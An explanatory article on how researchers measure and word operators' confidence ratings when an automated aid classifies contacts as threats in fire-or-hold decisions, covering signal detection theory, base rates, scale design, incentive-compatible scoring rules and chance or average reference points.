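# How operators rate their own chance of being right when supervising an automated threat-classification aid

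## The decision to fire or hold fire, and what counts as being correct

In studies of weapon and warning systems, stated confidence is the probability an operator gives that the decision they just made was correct. The operator watches for contacts (aircraft, ships, vehicles, buried objects or people) and decides whether to fire on each one or hold fire. An automated aid classifies each contact as a threat or a non-threat. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, collect these confidence ratings mostly in simulators. Their methods come from an older branch of psychology in which people answer quiz questions and then state how likely each answer is to be right.

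Some aids of this kind are already in service. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe the American Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision to identify targets and which US Central Command reportedly used extensively in the war against Iran. They add that most military decision aids are still in development, and that commanders and operators will have to exercise judgment over their output for the foreseeable future.

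### The task

*Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2018) divides the path from sensor to shot into four steps: taking sensor readings, classifying the object, determining whether the reading is reliable, and deciding to fire or hold fire. In the task considered here, the aid classifies the object, and the operator checks the classification and decides whether to fire.

The operator usually has some information that the aid lacks. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes a weapon system in which the automation might use a contact's electromagnetic signature while the human uses its optical one. The human can abort an engagement that the automation recommends or engage a contact that it has dismissed. One version of the system fires only if the human authorises it, and another fires unless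 the human stops it. Doing nothing is therefore sometimes a decision to fire, and a study that collects ratings only after a button press will miss those decisions.

Laboratory versions of the decision to fire are simpler. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, each marked with an enemy or ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and then launched a missile or withdrew.

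### Four outcomes

In the invented example used throughout, an aid processes 200 contacts, 50 of which are real threats. It alarms when it classifies a contact as a threat and otherwise stays silent. An alarm is a hit if the contact is a real threat and a false alarm if it is not. Silence is a miss if the contact is a real threat and a correct rejection if it is not. The aid alarms for 90% of the real threats, a hit rate of 0.90, and for 20% of the non-threats, a false-alarm rate of 0.20.

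| | Real threats | Non-threats | All contacts | Aid right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid alarms | 45 hits | 30 false alarms | 75 | 60% |
| Aid stays silent | 5 misses | 120 correct rejections | 125 | 96% |
| All contacts | 50 | 150 | 200 | 82.5% |
| Aid right | 90% | 80% | 82.5% | |

The base rate, the proportion of contacts that are real threats, is 50 in 200, or 25%. It depends on the environment and would be the same without the aid.

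The operator's decisions can also be classed as hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, with firing in place of the alarm and holding fire in place of silence. An operator who fires because of the aid's false alarm also commits a false alarm. An operator who overrides the aid, deciding against its output, may correct its error or make a wrong decision when the aid was right.

A decision counts as correct here if the operator identified the contact correctly, whether or not they followed procedure. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), operators in a simulated combat-control task use a decision tree to label contacts hostile or non-hostile. An operator who follows the tree without error still catches only 87% of the hostile contacts and mislabels 4.6% of the others. The operator could therefore be certain of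 having followed the procedure and still have good reason to doubt the answer. A correct identification also does not settle whether firing was lawful or wise, since rules of engagement may forbid an attack on a genuine threat.

All of this requires counting the contacts. Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, points out that a cargo screener receives separate items, so a tester can count the harmless ones it let through. A system that searches a road for buried bombs receives a continuous stream of data, so there is no natural count of the places where it correctly found nothing. Dividing the road into sections produces a count, but that count depends on how long the sections are. Readers of a mine-detection study therefore need to know how it defined its units to interpret the share of "hold" decisions that were correct.

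### Sensitivity and the response cutoff

Operators and aids may make errors because they are poor at telling threats from non-threats, or because they tell them apart well but require a great deal of evidence before calling anything a threat. Signal detection theory, a standard account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, separates these two causes.

The theory treats the evidence about each contact as a single number. Threats tend to produce higher numbers than non-threats, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average threat and the average non-threat, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the observer cannot tell threats from non-threats. The observer answers "threat" when the number is above the response cutoff. If the numbers for threats and non-threats follow bell curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, the aid in the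 example has a d′ of about 2.1, and its cutoff lies 0.84 standard deviations above the average non-threat. Lowering the cutoff would catch some of the five missed threats and raise the number of false alarms above 30, without changing sensitivity.

In a virtual-reality experiment reported in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), soldiers behaved as if they needed strong evidence to call a figure an enemy. The figure wore friendly or enemy camouflage and walked towards them down a street. When the pattern was unambiguous and the figure started close by, soldiers without a threat estimate on their display were wrong in about 10% of the cases they called enemy and 34% of those they called friendly. The researchers attribute this to training against friendly fire. The sample was small (29 soldiers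 after exclusions) and the estimates are imprecise, but a strict cutoff would produce this pattern, because an answer that people give reluctantly is more often right. This difference in error rates is a reason to score fire and hold decisions separately.

Where should the cutoff lie? That depends on the base rate and on what each outcome is worth. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula, where p is the probability of a threat:

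cutoff = (1 − p) / p × (value of a correct rejection − value of a false alarm) / (value of a hit − value of a miss)

The result is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence must be given a threat than given a non-threat before "threat" becomes the better answer. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the second fraction equals 1. With a base rate of 25% and no aid, the operator should then require a ratio of 3. After an alarm, the probability of a threat is 60% and the required ratio falls to about 0.67, so the operator should fire even if the evidence slightly favors a non-threat. If the aid gives no alarm, the probability is 4% and the required ratio rises to 24.

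An operator who uses the aid well therefore has two cutoffs, while one who ignores it has a single cutoff for every contact. The calculation assumes that the operator's own evidence is independent of the aid's, given what the contact really is. It also changes considerably when a false alarm means firing on an airliner.

### How often is the aid right?

The table contains five correct answers to this question. The aid is right about 82.5% of all contacts, 60% of those it alarms on, 96% of those it stays silent on, 90% of the real threats and 80% of the non-threats. A developer testing the aid on contacts of known identity measures the 90% and the 80%. An operator deciding whether to fire knows whether the aid has alarmed but not whether the contact is a threat, and so needs the 60% if it has alarmed or the 96% if it has not.

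The gap between these answers widens as threats become rarer. If only 10 of the 200 contacts were threats, the same aid would produce 9 hits and 38 false alarms. Only 19% of its alarms would be right, although its overall accuracy would barely change, from 82.5% to 80.5%. Cazares gives the example of a cargo screener that examines 10,100 items, 100 of them dangerous. It catches 90 of the 100 and raises a false alarm for only 5% of the harmless items, yet just 15% of its alarms are genuine. Operators may ignore or disable an alarm that is wrong so often. She describes a 1987 attack on a warship off Bahrain in which someone had turned off an audible warning because the beeping bothered him. The radar operator was looking away when the visual warning flashed, and 37 sailors died.

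Which measure of correctness people are given also affects what they do. In *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019), 60 participants steered simulated drones and looked for threats in the drones' photographs with the help of an imperfect detector. One group learned how often the detector was right overall, another how often its alarms and its silences were right, and the rest its hit and correct-rejection rates. With the less reliable of two detectors, silence was right 92% of the time. The group that knew this accepted silence without checking the photographs in 84% of cases, against 47% for the group with the overall figure and 38% for the group with hit and correct-rejection rates. It used the time saved to steer better. Knowing how often alarms and silences were right therefore helped people decide where to look, but all the groups detected threats with nearly the same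 accuracy.

"Hit rate" has two meanings. In signal detection it is the proportion of real threats that the observer called threats, which is 90% for the aid. Psychologists who study confidence have also used it for the proportion of a person's answers that were correct. In that sense the aid's hit rate would be 82.5%, or 60% for its alarms alone. "Share correct" is a safer name for this second quantity. A hit rate from a study of operators' confidence can be compared with other figures only after checking its denominator. "Sensitivity" is also ambiguous because, as Du and colleagues note, it can mean either the hit rate or d′.

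### Confidence, trust and perceived control

An operator who has just fired can report at least three different things. Stated confidence is how likely the operator thinks it is that firing was correct. Trust is how far the operator expects the aid to be right. Perceived control is the operator's feeling or judgement that the decision and its result were their own doing.

Confidence in a decision, trust in the aid and sense of control can differ without any inconsistency. Suppose an operator in the example knows the aid's record exactly and has no other information. After an alarm, this operator may fire and should state a 60% chance of being right. After silence, the operator should hold fire and state 96%. The operator's general opinion of the aid is the same in both cases. Another operator, who can clearly see a civilian airliner through a telescope, overrides an alarm with high confidence,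 little trust in that alarm and a strong sense of control.

Trust is also distinct from reliance, which is the behaviour of following the aid's output. Some researchers use "reliance" only for following the aid's silences and call following its alarms "compliance". The three groups in the drone experiment differed widely in how often they accepted the aid's silence without checking, but their trust ratings did not differ reliably. Du and colleagues concede that their single rating line may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference. Following advice does not necessarily raise confidence either. In the first experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, participants who switched to the robot's answer rated their confidence at 48.9 out of 100 before switching and 48.4 afterwards.

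That scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, and participants were not asked for a percentage chance of being right. The difference between their first-answer accuracy (72.1% of trials) and their average first rating (55.3) therefore does not show that they underestimated themselves by 17 points.

The closest questions on perceived control come from Douer and Meyer's 2019 experiments, in which students sorted items using a red or green indicator. Afterwards they rated separately whether the system could tell good items from faulty ones, whether they could do so unaided, and how far they had relied on the system more than on their own abilities. None of these ratings was about whether a particular decision was correct, and they cannot be combined to produce a measure of stated confidence. Formal authority is also a separate matter, because an operator who fires at every alarm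 and holds fire whenever the aid is silent has the final word on all 200 contacts but changes none of the outcomes.

People who oversee warning systems have a practical reason to want operators' stated confidence measured. They rely on the operator to catch the aid's errors, and an operator who is equally sure of good and bad decisions has no cue for when to look again. Kahn and colleagues distinguish automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automation, from algorithm aversion, the rejection of automated advice in favour of one's own judgment. As an example of aversion, they cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after, they say, rejecting the combat system's correct identification. International texts have concentrated on automation bias: a declaration on military AI endorsed by nearly 60 states calls for training to mitigate it, and a draft from the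 United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons calls on states to detect and correct it. Inspectors can check stated confidence by comparing each rating with what the contact turned out to be. A simulator can provide hundreds of these comparisons without waiting for an accident such as the Patriot shootdowns of allied aircraft in 2003.

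## Wording the confidence question and choosing the scale

A researcher can check a rating against what the contact turned out to be only if the operator rated the event the researcher meant. The question "How confident are you?" doesn't specify that event. An operator who has just fired at an alarm might answer with the chance that the shot was right, or with a general feeling about the aid.

### Which event to rate

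The usual wordings are "my decision was correct", "this contact is a threat" and "the aid is right". For any one contact, the probability that each statement is true follows from the probability of a threat. The probability that the decision was correct equals the probability of a threat if the operator fires, and 100% minus that probability if the operator holds fire. In the example of 200 contacts, an operator who knows the aid's record and has no other evidence should answer as follows.

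| Aid's output and operator's decision | "This contact is a threat" | "The aid is right" | "My decision was correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, operator fires | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Alarm, operator holds fire | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Silence, operator fires | 4% | 96% | 4% |
| Silence, operator holds fire | 4% | 96% | 96% |

A researcher who has only threat ratings can convert them into stated confidence if the record shows which decision went with each rating. Unconverted ratings are misleading for hold decisions, because an operator who holds fire and puts the chance of a threat at 4% would appear almost certain of having made a mistake.

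Converting answers to the threat question into confidence ratings assumes that people answer both questions consistently, and they may not. If the study needs stated confidence, it is safer to ask for it directly and use the threat question on a sample of contacts as a check. An advantage of the threat question is that an operator can answer it before deciding anything.

Naming the event in the question may not make people rate it. In *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*, Caziot and Mamassian (2021) biased what people saw, using visual after-effects in one experiment and changing how often each stimulus appeared in another. Confidence followed the biased perceptions. They argue that people judge whether a decision is consistent with their own perception, and cannot tell how biased that perception is. If this holds for operators, one who regularly mistakes a particular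 friendly aircraft for a hostile one will be wrong with high confidence, however carefully the researcher words the question.

### One decision or a whole block

Researchers can ask for a rating after every contact, or ask once after a block how many decisions were right. In principle, the answers should agree. In a block of 200 contacts, an operator who always follows the aid and knows its record would state 60% for 75 contacts and 96% for the other 125. Those ratings average 82.5%, so the operator should estimate 165 correct decisions.

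Asking people how confident they are in each answer can give a very different result from asking how many they got right. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, gave 80 students 350 questions with two possible answers each. The students rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100% and, after each block of 50 questions, estimated how many they had got right. On a block of general-knowledge questions, their confidence averaged 66.7%, but only 52.9% of their answers were correct. Their estimates of how many they got right in that block were only about one answer too low on average, though this was partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, with 44 students guessing too low and 35 too high.

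The other 300 questions asked which of two randomly drawn German cities had more inhabitants. On these, the single ratings averaged 70.8%, almost matching the 71.7% of answers that were correct, and the block estimates were about nine answers too low.

Gigerenzer and colleagues explain the difference by what each question brings to mind. Someone deciding whether Heidelberg is larger than Bonn thinks of facts that are usually good guides, such as which city has a leading football team. Someone estimating a score out of 50 thinks of earlier quizzes, whose setters like misleading questions. People therefore rate their confidence in single answers too high when the setter has picked tricky pairs, and estimate their total score too low when the pairs weren't picked to be tricky.

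Someone chooses the contacts in a military exercise, just as someone chooses the questions in a quiz. If that person fills the exercise with decoys, this account predicts that operators' single ratings will be too high and their block estimates about right. If the contacts are sampled from routine traffic, it predicts that the block estimates will be too low. These predictions are extrapolated from quiz questions, and critics of the theory have replied that judgements of frequency also have large biases.

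Telling people what the percentages mean does not stop them from rating their confidence too high. In a second experiment, Gigerenzer and colleagues told 97 students that each confidence rating should match the percentage of answers given that rating that were correct, but ratings on the general-knowledge questions were still 14 to 16 points too high. Rewording the question had more effect in the three experiments reported in *Effects of a relative-frequency elicitation question on likelihood judgment accuracy*. Students judged either the probability that an answer was correct or how many they would get right out of 100 questions on which they felt equally certain. The second wording produced lower ratings and fewer claims of complete certainty, which is an improvement only for people who were overconfident to begin with.

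A block estimate is quick and does not interrupt the task, but a single number cannot show whether the operator was surer of the right decisions than of the wrong ones. Asking separately about the contacts fired on and the contacts left alone provides a little of this information. In the example, an operator who follows the aid should estimate 45 correct out of 75 for the first group and 120 out of 125 for the second. Any further detail requires ratings of single decisions, including decisions to do nothing.

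### From 50% or from 0%?

When there are two possible answers, psychologists often start the confidence scale at 50%, because a person who thinks their answer is probably wrong should have given the other one. This assumes that people choose whichever answer is more likely to be correct, but an operator with a weapon may have good reason to choose the less likely one.

Suppose that a miss costs four times as much as a wrongful shot and that correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability of a threat, holding fire has an average cost of 4p and firing has an average cost of 1 − p. Firing is cheaper when

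1 − p < 4p, which means p > 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%.

More generally, the threshold is the cost of a wrongful shot divided by the sum of the costs of a wrongful shot and a missed threat. With these costs, an operator with no information about any of the 200 contacts should now fire on all of them, because the base rate of 25% is above the threshold. The 150 wrongful shots would cost 150 units, while missing all 50 threats would cost 200. Only a quarter of the decisions would be correct, so the operator should report a 25% chance of being right on each one.

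The same thing can happen on a single contact when the aid is working. The aid alarms, so the probability of a threat is 60%. The operator then notices a feature that is 3.5 times as likely in a non-threat as in a threat, and the probability falls to 30%. Firing now has an expected loss of 0.7 and holding fire 1.2, so the operator fires despite expecting to be wrong. The operator's confidence is 30%, but on a scale that begins at 50%, the lowest available answer is 20 points too high. Over a hundred such contacts, about 30 of the shots would be right, and an operator who answered 50% each time would look overconfident by 20 points even though they had estimated every probability correctly.

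Reversing the relative harms gives the same result for hold decisions. If a wrongful shot is four times as bad as a miss, perhaps because airliners use the same airspace, the threshold for firing rises to 80%. An operator who thinks a contact is 70% likely to be a threat should then hold fire, although there is again only a 30% chance that treating it as a non-threat is correct.

An operator who fires on a contact with a 30% chance of being a threat may be certain that firing was right, so the confidence question must define "correct" as having identified the contact correctly.

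It also helps to tell operators to leave the consequences of an error out of the rating, because people do not always do so unprompted. Locke and Gaffin-Cahn found that one group of observers let the payoffs for right and wrong answers shift their confidence as well as their decisions, which was a mistake because a payoff does not make an answer more likely to be true. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* (2025) found that changes in payoffs and in the base rate both affected confidence, but less than they affected decisions. For the base rate, the smaller shift in confidence may be an error, because a higher base rate does make a threat more likely.

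Extending the scale to 0% seems to do little harm. In their second experiment, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 47 of the students a full scale and told them to use the lower half if they regretted a choice. Only 1.1% of their ratings were below 50%. Average overconfidence was much the same on the full scale as on the half scale, at 14.4 points against 16.4 on the general-knowledge questions and 3.7 against 1.8 on the cities. Being wrong had the same consequences whichever answer a student chose, so students seldom had a reason to go below 50%. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often operators would need the lower half.

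A low rating on the full scale can also be a slip, a change of mind, or a threat rating entered by mistake after a hold decision. Clear labels at 0%, 50% and 100% make that mistaken threat rating less likely. Adding other marks, such as one for chance accuracy, is a separate choice. The steps should be fine enough for the task. *Postdecision Evidence Integration and Depressive Symptoms* used a slider with nine positions from 0% to 100%. If the positions are evenly spaced, they are 12.5 points apart, and the closest one to 96% is 100%. An operator who wanted to state 96% after the aid's silence would then have to claim certainty.

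### Words and numbered steps

Like the ratings Holbrook and colleagues collected, verbal ratings and ratings from 1 to 7 cannot show over- or underconfidence, because neither "very confident" nor 5 out of 7 corresponds to a specific percentage of correct judgments. Dividing a rating by 7 and calling the result a percentage does not solve this.

A scale from 0 to 100 is ambiguous if the instructions don't define its numbers. Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2014), in *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory*, told one group of participants that they could treat such a scale as percentages or just use higher numbers when they felt surer. An answer of 70 could therefore mean a 70% chance of being right to one participant and only "surer than 60" to another.

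Ratings of this kind still rank decisions. If an operator tends to rate right decisions higher than wrong ones, the ratings discriminate, whatever the numbers mean. A study that needs only discrimination can therefore use words. One argument for words is Zimmer's view, cited by Gigerenzer and colleagues, that people express uncertainty more realistically in words than in numbers. To measure calibration with words, a researcher has to tell operators beforehand which range of percentages each word covers.

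### Paying for honest ratings

Economists often pay participants according to how well their ratings match the outcomes, to make honest answers worth the effort. The payment rule must make honest ratings earn the most. Paying in proportion to confidence whenever the decision is correct would fail, because everyone would claim 100%.

The quadratic rule meets this requirement. The version in the study with the nine-position slider gives

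points = 100 × [1 − (outcome − stated confidence)²],

where the outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, and stated confidence is a fraction. The squared difference is also the basis of the Brier score, a common measure of the accuracy of probability ratings. For an operator who believes that firing has a 60% chance of being correct, the rule works out like this:

| Stated confidence | Points if correct | Points if wrong | Average at a true 60% |
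|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 60% | 84 | 64 | 76 |
| 80% | 96 | 36 | 72 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 60 |

An honest rating earns the most points on average, but an operator who dislikes risk may report 50% to get a guaranteed 75 points instead of an average of 76. Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* proposes a way to remove this incentive. Instead of awarding points, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and awards a fixed prize if the rating's squared error is smaller than that number. A rating of 60% on a correct decision has a squared error of 0.16, so it wins the prize 84% of the time. Because the prize is fixed, the operator can only improve the chance of winning it, and an honest rating makes that chance as large as possible.

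People often misreport probabilities when they can see how each possible report affects their chance of winning. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the exact probability that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report it for a chance at $8, so a correct answer required only repeating the number. The share of false reports was 41.5% when the screen showed the chances of winning attached to each possible report, compared with 21.7% when students knew only that accurate reports gave them the best chance.

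The false reports in the first group leaned towards 50%, perhaps because of how the payoffs work. A student who reports 70% instead of a true 80% lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, and raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. That trade can look worthwhile, although it slightly lowers the overall chance of winning. One student described staying near 50% because it gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had picked. In another group, which learned the odds gradually from feedback, false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. The quadratic rule had a similar problem when Danz and colleagues tested it. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the pull towards the centre by reanalysing the original data, so it does not show that the effect would recur in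 new participants.

For the aid in the example, the distortion would be worst after silence, when the honest rating for holding fire is 96%. The payment rule would make operators who moved towards 50% look underconfident about their hold decisions. The distortion can also affect comparisons between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on competition in which men had been more confident of winning than women. The gap was 15 percentage points when participants were not given details of the odds, but 4 points and no longer statistically significant when they were.

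Describing the random draw in words, without the table of odds, kept false reports down to 24.5%. A reasonable compromise for a study of operators seems to be telling them that honest ratings give the best chance of the prize, describing the draw, and giving the figures to anyone who asks. When Danz and colleagues offered the figures on request at the end of the session, one participant in 60 asked for them.

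In another method, matching probability, the operator states the lowest chance of winning a lottery that they would accept in place of being paid for a correct decision. A random draw then sets the lottery's actual chance. If it is higher than the operator's figure, the operator plays the lottery. Otherwise, the operator is paid if the decision was correct. Massoni and colleagues compared this method with the quadratic rule and with unpaid ratings in 113 people who judged which of two circles held more dots. Matching probability came closest to the confidence that signal detection theory predicted. However, the comparison puts unpaid ratings at a disadvantage, because only the people who gave them were free to use the scale as they liked. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* (2026) adopted matching probability partly because of such results.

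Matching probability suits fire decisions less well. Massoni and colleagues drew the lottery's chance of winning from a range of 40% to 100%, so every rating below 40% had the same consequences and an operator had no incentive to report 30% rather than 10%. A wider range would fix that, but not the more serious problem that the method pays more when decisions are correct. An operator therefore earns more by holding fire with a 70% chance of being right than by firing with a 30% chance, even when a miss would be harmful enough to make firing the better decision. The quadratic rule avoids this problem because honest ratings of 30% and 70% both earn 79 points on average.

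Payment may not be worth the trouble. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises an online experiment in which Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared both lottery-based methods with simple unpaid questions. The lottery methods' theoretical advantages did not always produce better data. A badly specified prize can also backfire. In their first experiment, Gigerenzer and colleagues promised some students 20 marks or a bottle of champagne for the best performance, without saying how they would measure it. Of these students, those who had not been warned about overconfidence became more confident but no more accurate.

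### A maritime study and what its ratings permit

In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 35 participants, most of them students, who monitored simulated shipping in 12-minute scenarios of 30 contacts each. Participants counted how many of a contact's seven features looked suspicious and classified it as friendly (0 to 2), uncertain (3 or 4) or suspect (5 to 7). They had no weapon to fire. They also worked without an aid, because the researchers wanted a baseline before introducing one.

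"Uncertain" here is a classification of the contact, so a participant who counts three suspicious features can be completely sure that "uncertain" is the right answer. A reader who treats these answers as expressions of doubt will misread the data. With three classes, a pure guess is right only a third of the time if the classes are equally common, so a scale starting at 50% would have been unsuitable even if all errors had been equally serious.

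Participants rated their self-confidence in their overall classification performance once per scenario, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 74.04, and 80.80% of classifications were correct. The published description of the scale does not define a rating of 74 as "74% of my classifications were correct", so the gap of about 7 points does not show underconfidence.

The ratings were intended for comparing scenarios, and they do allow that. Average self-confidence did not differ significantly between scenarios, although accuracy ranged from 77% to 85%. Because one rating covered all 30 contacts, the ratings cannot show whether participants knew which of their answers to doubt. Participants were right 90% to 96% of the time when they called a contact suspect, depending on the scenario, but only 74% to 83% of the time when they called one friendly.

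Schulze and colleagues did calculate over- and underconfidence for a different task, a set of true-or-false questions about what had happened in the scenario. Participants rated their confidence in each answer, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 8 to 14 points. This gap depends on how the researchers converted an ordinal scale into numbers, and it doesn't apply to the classifications.

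### A model question

For a study in which an operator fires or holds fire on each contact, the question after a shot could read:

> You fired on this contact. What is the chance that it was a real threat, meaning your decision was correct? Answer from 0% (certainly wrong) through 50% (as likely right as wrong) to 100% (certainly right).

After a hold decision, the first two sentences become "You held fire on this contact. What is the chance that it was not a threat, so that your decision was correct?" The instructions should add that the rating is about whether the contact was a threat, not how bad a mistake would be. The question should come at the same moment every time, because a rating given before the aid's advice means something different from one given after it.

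Published questions often fall short of this in ways that a reader can spot from the methods section:

| Question or scale | Fault |
|---|---|
| "How confident are you?" | Names no event, so there is nothing to compare the answer with |
| "How confident are you in this target?" | Could mean the threat, the aid's label or the decision to fire |
| "Was firing the right decision?" | An operator can be sure that the shot was justified and still doubt that the contact was a threat |
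| "How sure are you that you and the system were right?" | Combines two events, which differ whenever the operator overrides the aid |
| "How well did you do?", once per session | Cannot separate fire from hold decisions, or right ones from wrong ones |
| 50% to 100%, with unequal costs | Cannot record a justified decision that the operator expects to be wrong |
| 0 to 100, with no stated meaning | Looks like a percentage but supports only comparisons of higher and lower |
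| A rating only after a button press | Leaves out decisions that the operator made by doing nothing |

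## Telling operators what chance and average performance are

The labels in the model question define the numbers on the scale. A designer can also add marks that describe how well people do. A mark such as "50% = guessing" is a chance reference, which gives the share of answers that someone without information would get right. A mark such as "average = 80%" is an average-performance reference, which gives the share that a typical earlier participant got right.

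There are sensible reasons to tell operators both figures. Without the chance level, an operator used to school marks may think of 60% as a modest pass, when on a task with two equally common answers it is only a little better than tossing a coin. The average gives operators a rough idea of how hard the task is, which they may otherwise lack, especially if nobody tells them which of their decisions were right.

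No published study of fire-or-hold decisions appears to have told operators what both chance and average performance are. Holbrook and colleagues labelled only the two ends of their scale and gave participants no feedback on accuracy during the task. In *Measuring decision accuracy and confidence* (2018), people acting as naval air-defence operators rated their confidence after each decision, and the abstract mentions no reference points. Predictions about operators therefore have to rely on studies that used quizzes, classroom tests and picture tasks.

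### Chance has several values

Someone who knows nothing about the individual contacts can still follow different rules, and each rule gives a different share correct. In the example of 200 contacts, the random rules would produce these results on average:

| Rule | Fire decisions right | Hold decisions right | All decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire on every contact | 50 of 200 | none made | 25% |
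| Toss a coin | 25 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 50% |
| Fire at random on a quarter of contacts | 12.5 of 50 | 112.5 of 150 | 62.5% |
| Hold fire on every contact | none made | 150 of 200 | 75% |
| Follow the aid | 45 of 75 | 120 of 125 | 82.5% |

If b is the base rate and f is the share of contacts fired on, the formula for the rules that ignore the aid is

share correct = f × b + (1 − f) × (1 − b).

Following the aid is a separate benchmark, because it uses information about each contact. Among the other rules, holding fire every time is correct most often, but an operator has to know that most contacts are not threats to choose it. It may also be the wrong choice, for example when a miss does much more harm than a wrongful shot.

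For single decisions, the label "50% = guessing" is therefore misleading. An operator who has no evidence about a contact and holds fire has a 75% chance of being right. If the label leads such operators to answer 50%, they will look underconfident by 25 points. An operator who fires without evidence has a 25% chance of being right, so an answer of 50% is 25 points too high. The label "as likely right as wrong" avoids the problem because it defines 50% without referring to guessing.

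The choice of chance value also affects how researchers describe skill. *Skill and self-knowledge*, a study of people solving visual reasoning puzzles, rescaled each score so that chance became 0 and a perfect score became 100. On this scale, the same decisions by someone who always follows the aid would score 65 if chance means a coin toss, 53 if it means firing at random on a quarter of contacts, and 30 if it means holding fire every time.

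When threats are rare, an operator who never fires can be right more often than the aid. With 10 threats among 200 contacts, that operator would be right 95% of the time and the aid 80.5%, but the operator would miss all 10 threats. Telling operators that chance is 95% would be accurate, but it could make them think that their skill hardly matters or that they should stop firing.

A researcher can remove the ambiguity by making half of the contacts threats, since every uninformed rule is then expected to be right 50% of the time, but this makes the task less realistic. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, 82% of the aid's alarms would be right, compared with 60% when a quarter of contacts are threats, and 89% of its silences would be right, compared with 96%. Operators who learned to trust alarms in that simulator would trust them too much where only a quarter of contacts are threats.

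People seem to understand what chance performance means when it describes an aid. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Douneva and colleagues in which people disregarded recommendations after learning that a coin flip had generated them. This does not show whether people can use the same information to judge their own decisions.

### Whose average?

"Average = 80%" means little unless operators know whether the people averaged had the aid. If they had it, they did slightly worse than the 82.5% they would have reached by always following it. If they worked without it, they did five points better than never firing, and an operator with the aid might reasonably expect to do better than 80%.

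The base rate of threats also affects accuracy, even when people's ability stays the same. Suppose a cautious participant fires on 60% of the real threats and 5% of the non-threats. This participant is right 86% of the time when the base rate is 25%, but only 77.5% of the time when it is 50%, because more of the contacts are then threats, which the participant gets wrong more often than non-threats.

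The average also depends on who was sampled. An average for students may be of little use for judging trained crews, and one that leaves out people who gave up will be too high. The stakes can also change the average. In the naval study, participants were more accurate but less confident when decisions were critical, so an average from a session full of critical decisions would be a poor guide to a routine one.

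An operator's own practice score can be a poor reference for their test performance. Kahn and colleagues gave participants five practice trials in identifying aircraft, with immediate feedback, partly to establish a personal baseline. Five trials are enough to check that someone understands the task, but too few to measure skill precisely. A person who is right 80% of the time will get all five right about one time in three. The practice images were also clear and untimed, so scores on them would overstate how well participants would do on a test with obscured images and a time limit.

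### How a number on the scale changes the answers

People estimating an uncertain quantity tend to answer too close to a number they have just seen, an effect known as anchoring. The classic demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). As *The Anchoring Effect in Study Time Allocation* recounts, participants saw a wheel of fortune produce a number unrelated to the question they were about to answer. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. Participants who had seen 65 estimated 45%, and those who had seen 10 gave a much lower estimate.

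Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring by proposing that people start from the number they are given and do not adjust far enough. In a later account, selective accessibility, people first consider whether the number might be right, which brings supporting evidence to mind. An operator who sees "average = 80%" might consider whether they were right about 80% of the time and then remember the contacts that fit that figure.

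Unlike a random number from a wheel, the average score of earlier participants is relevant to an operator's rating. An operator who knows nothing about their own ability has no better estimate than the average, so moving towards it can be reasonable. But a researcher who sees the rating cannot tell how much of it came from the operator's experience of the task and how much from the average they were given.

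Evidence from education suggests that other people's scores affect self-ratings. Bol and Hacker (2012), in *Calibration Research*, review an experiment by Carvalho and Yuzawa in which some participants saw the average score of an invented group of fellow students before rating themselves. Participants who saw higher averages gave themselves higher ratings, and those with little confidence may have been particularly susceptible. Another study in the review, by Zhao and Linderholm, used peers' performance to correct people's judgements of how well they had understood a text.

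Feedback on a person's own results can have a similar effect. Urban and Urban (2021), in *Anchoring Effect of Performance Feedback on Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring*, gave preschool children feedback as they completed number and object patterns. The feedback made the children's predictions more accurate, but they relied on it more than on their experience of the task when they judged their performance afterwards. Adults have more practice at judging themselves, so this is only weak evidence about operators.

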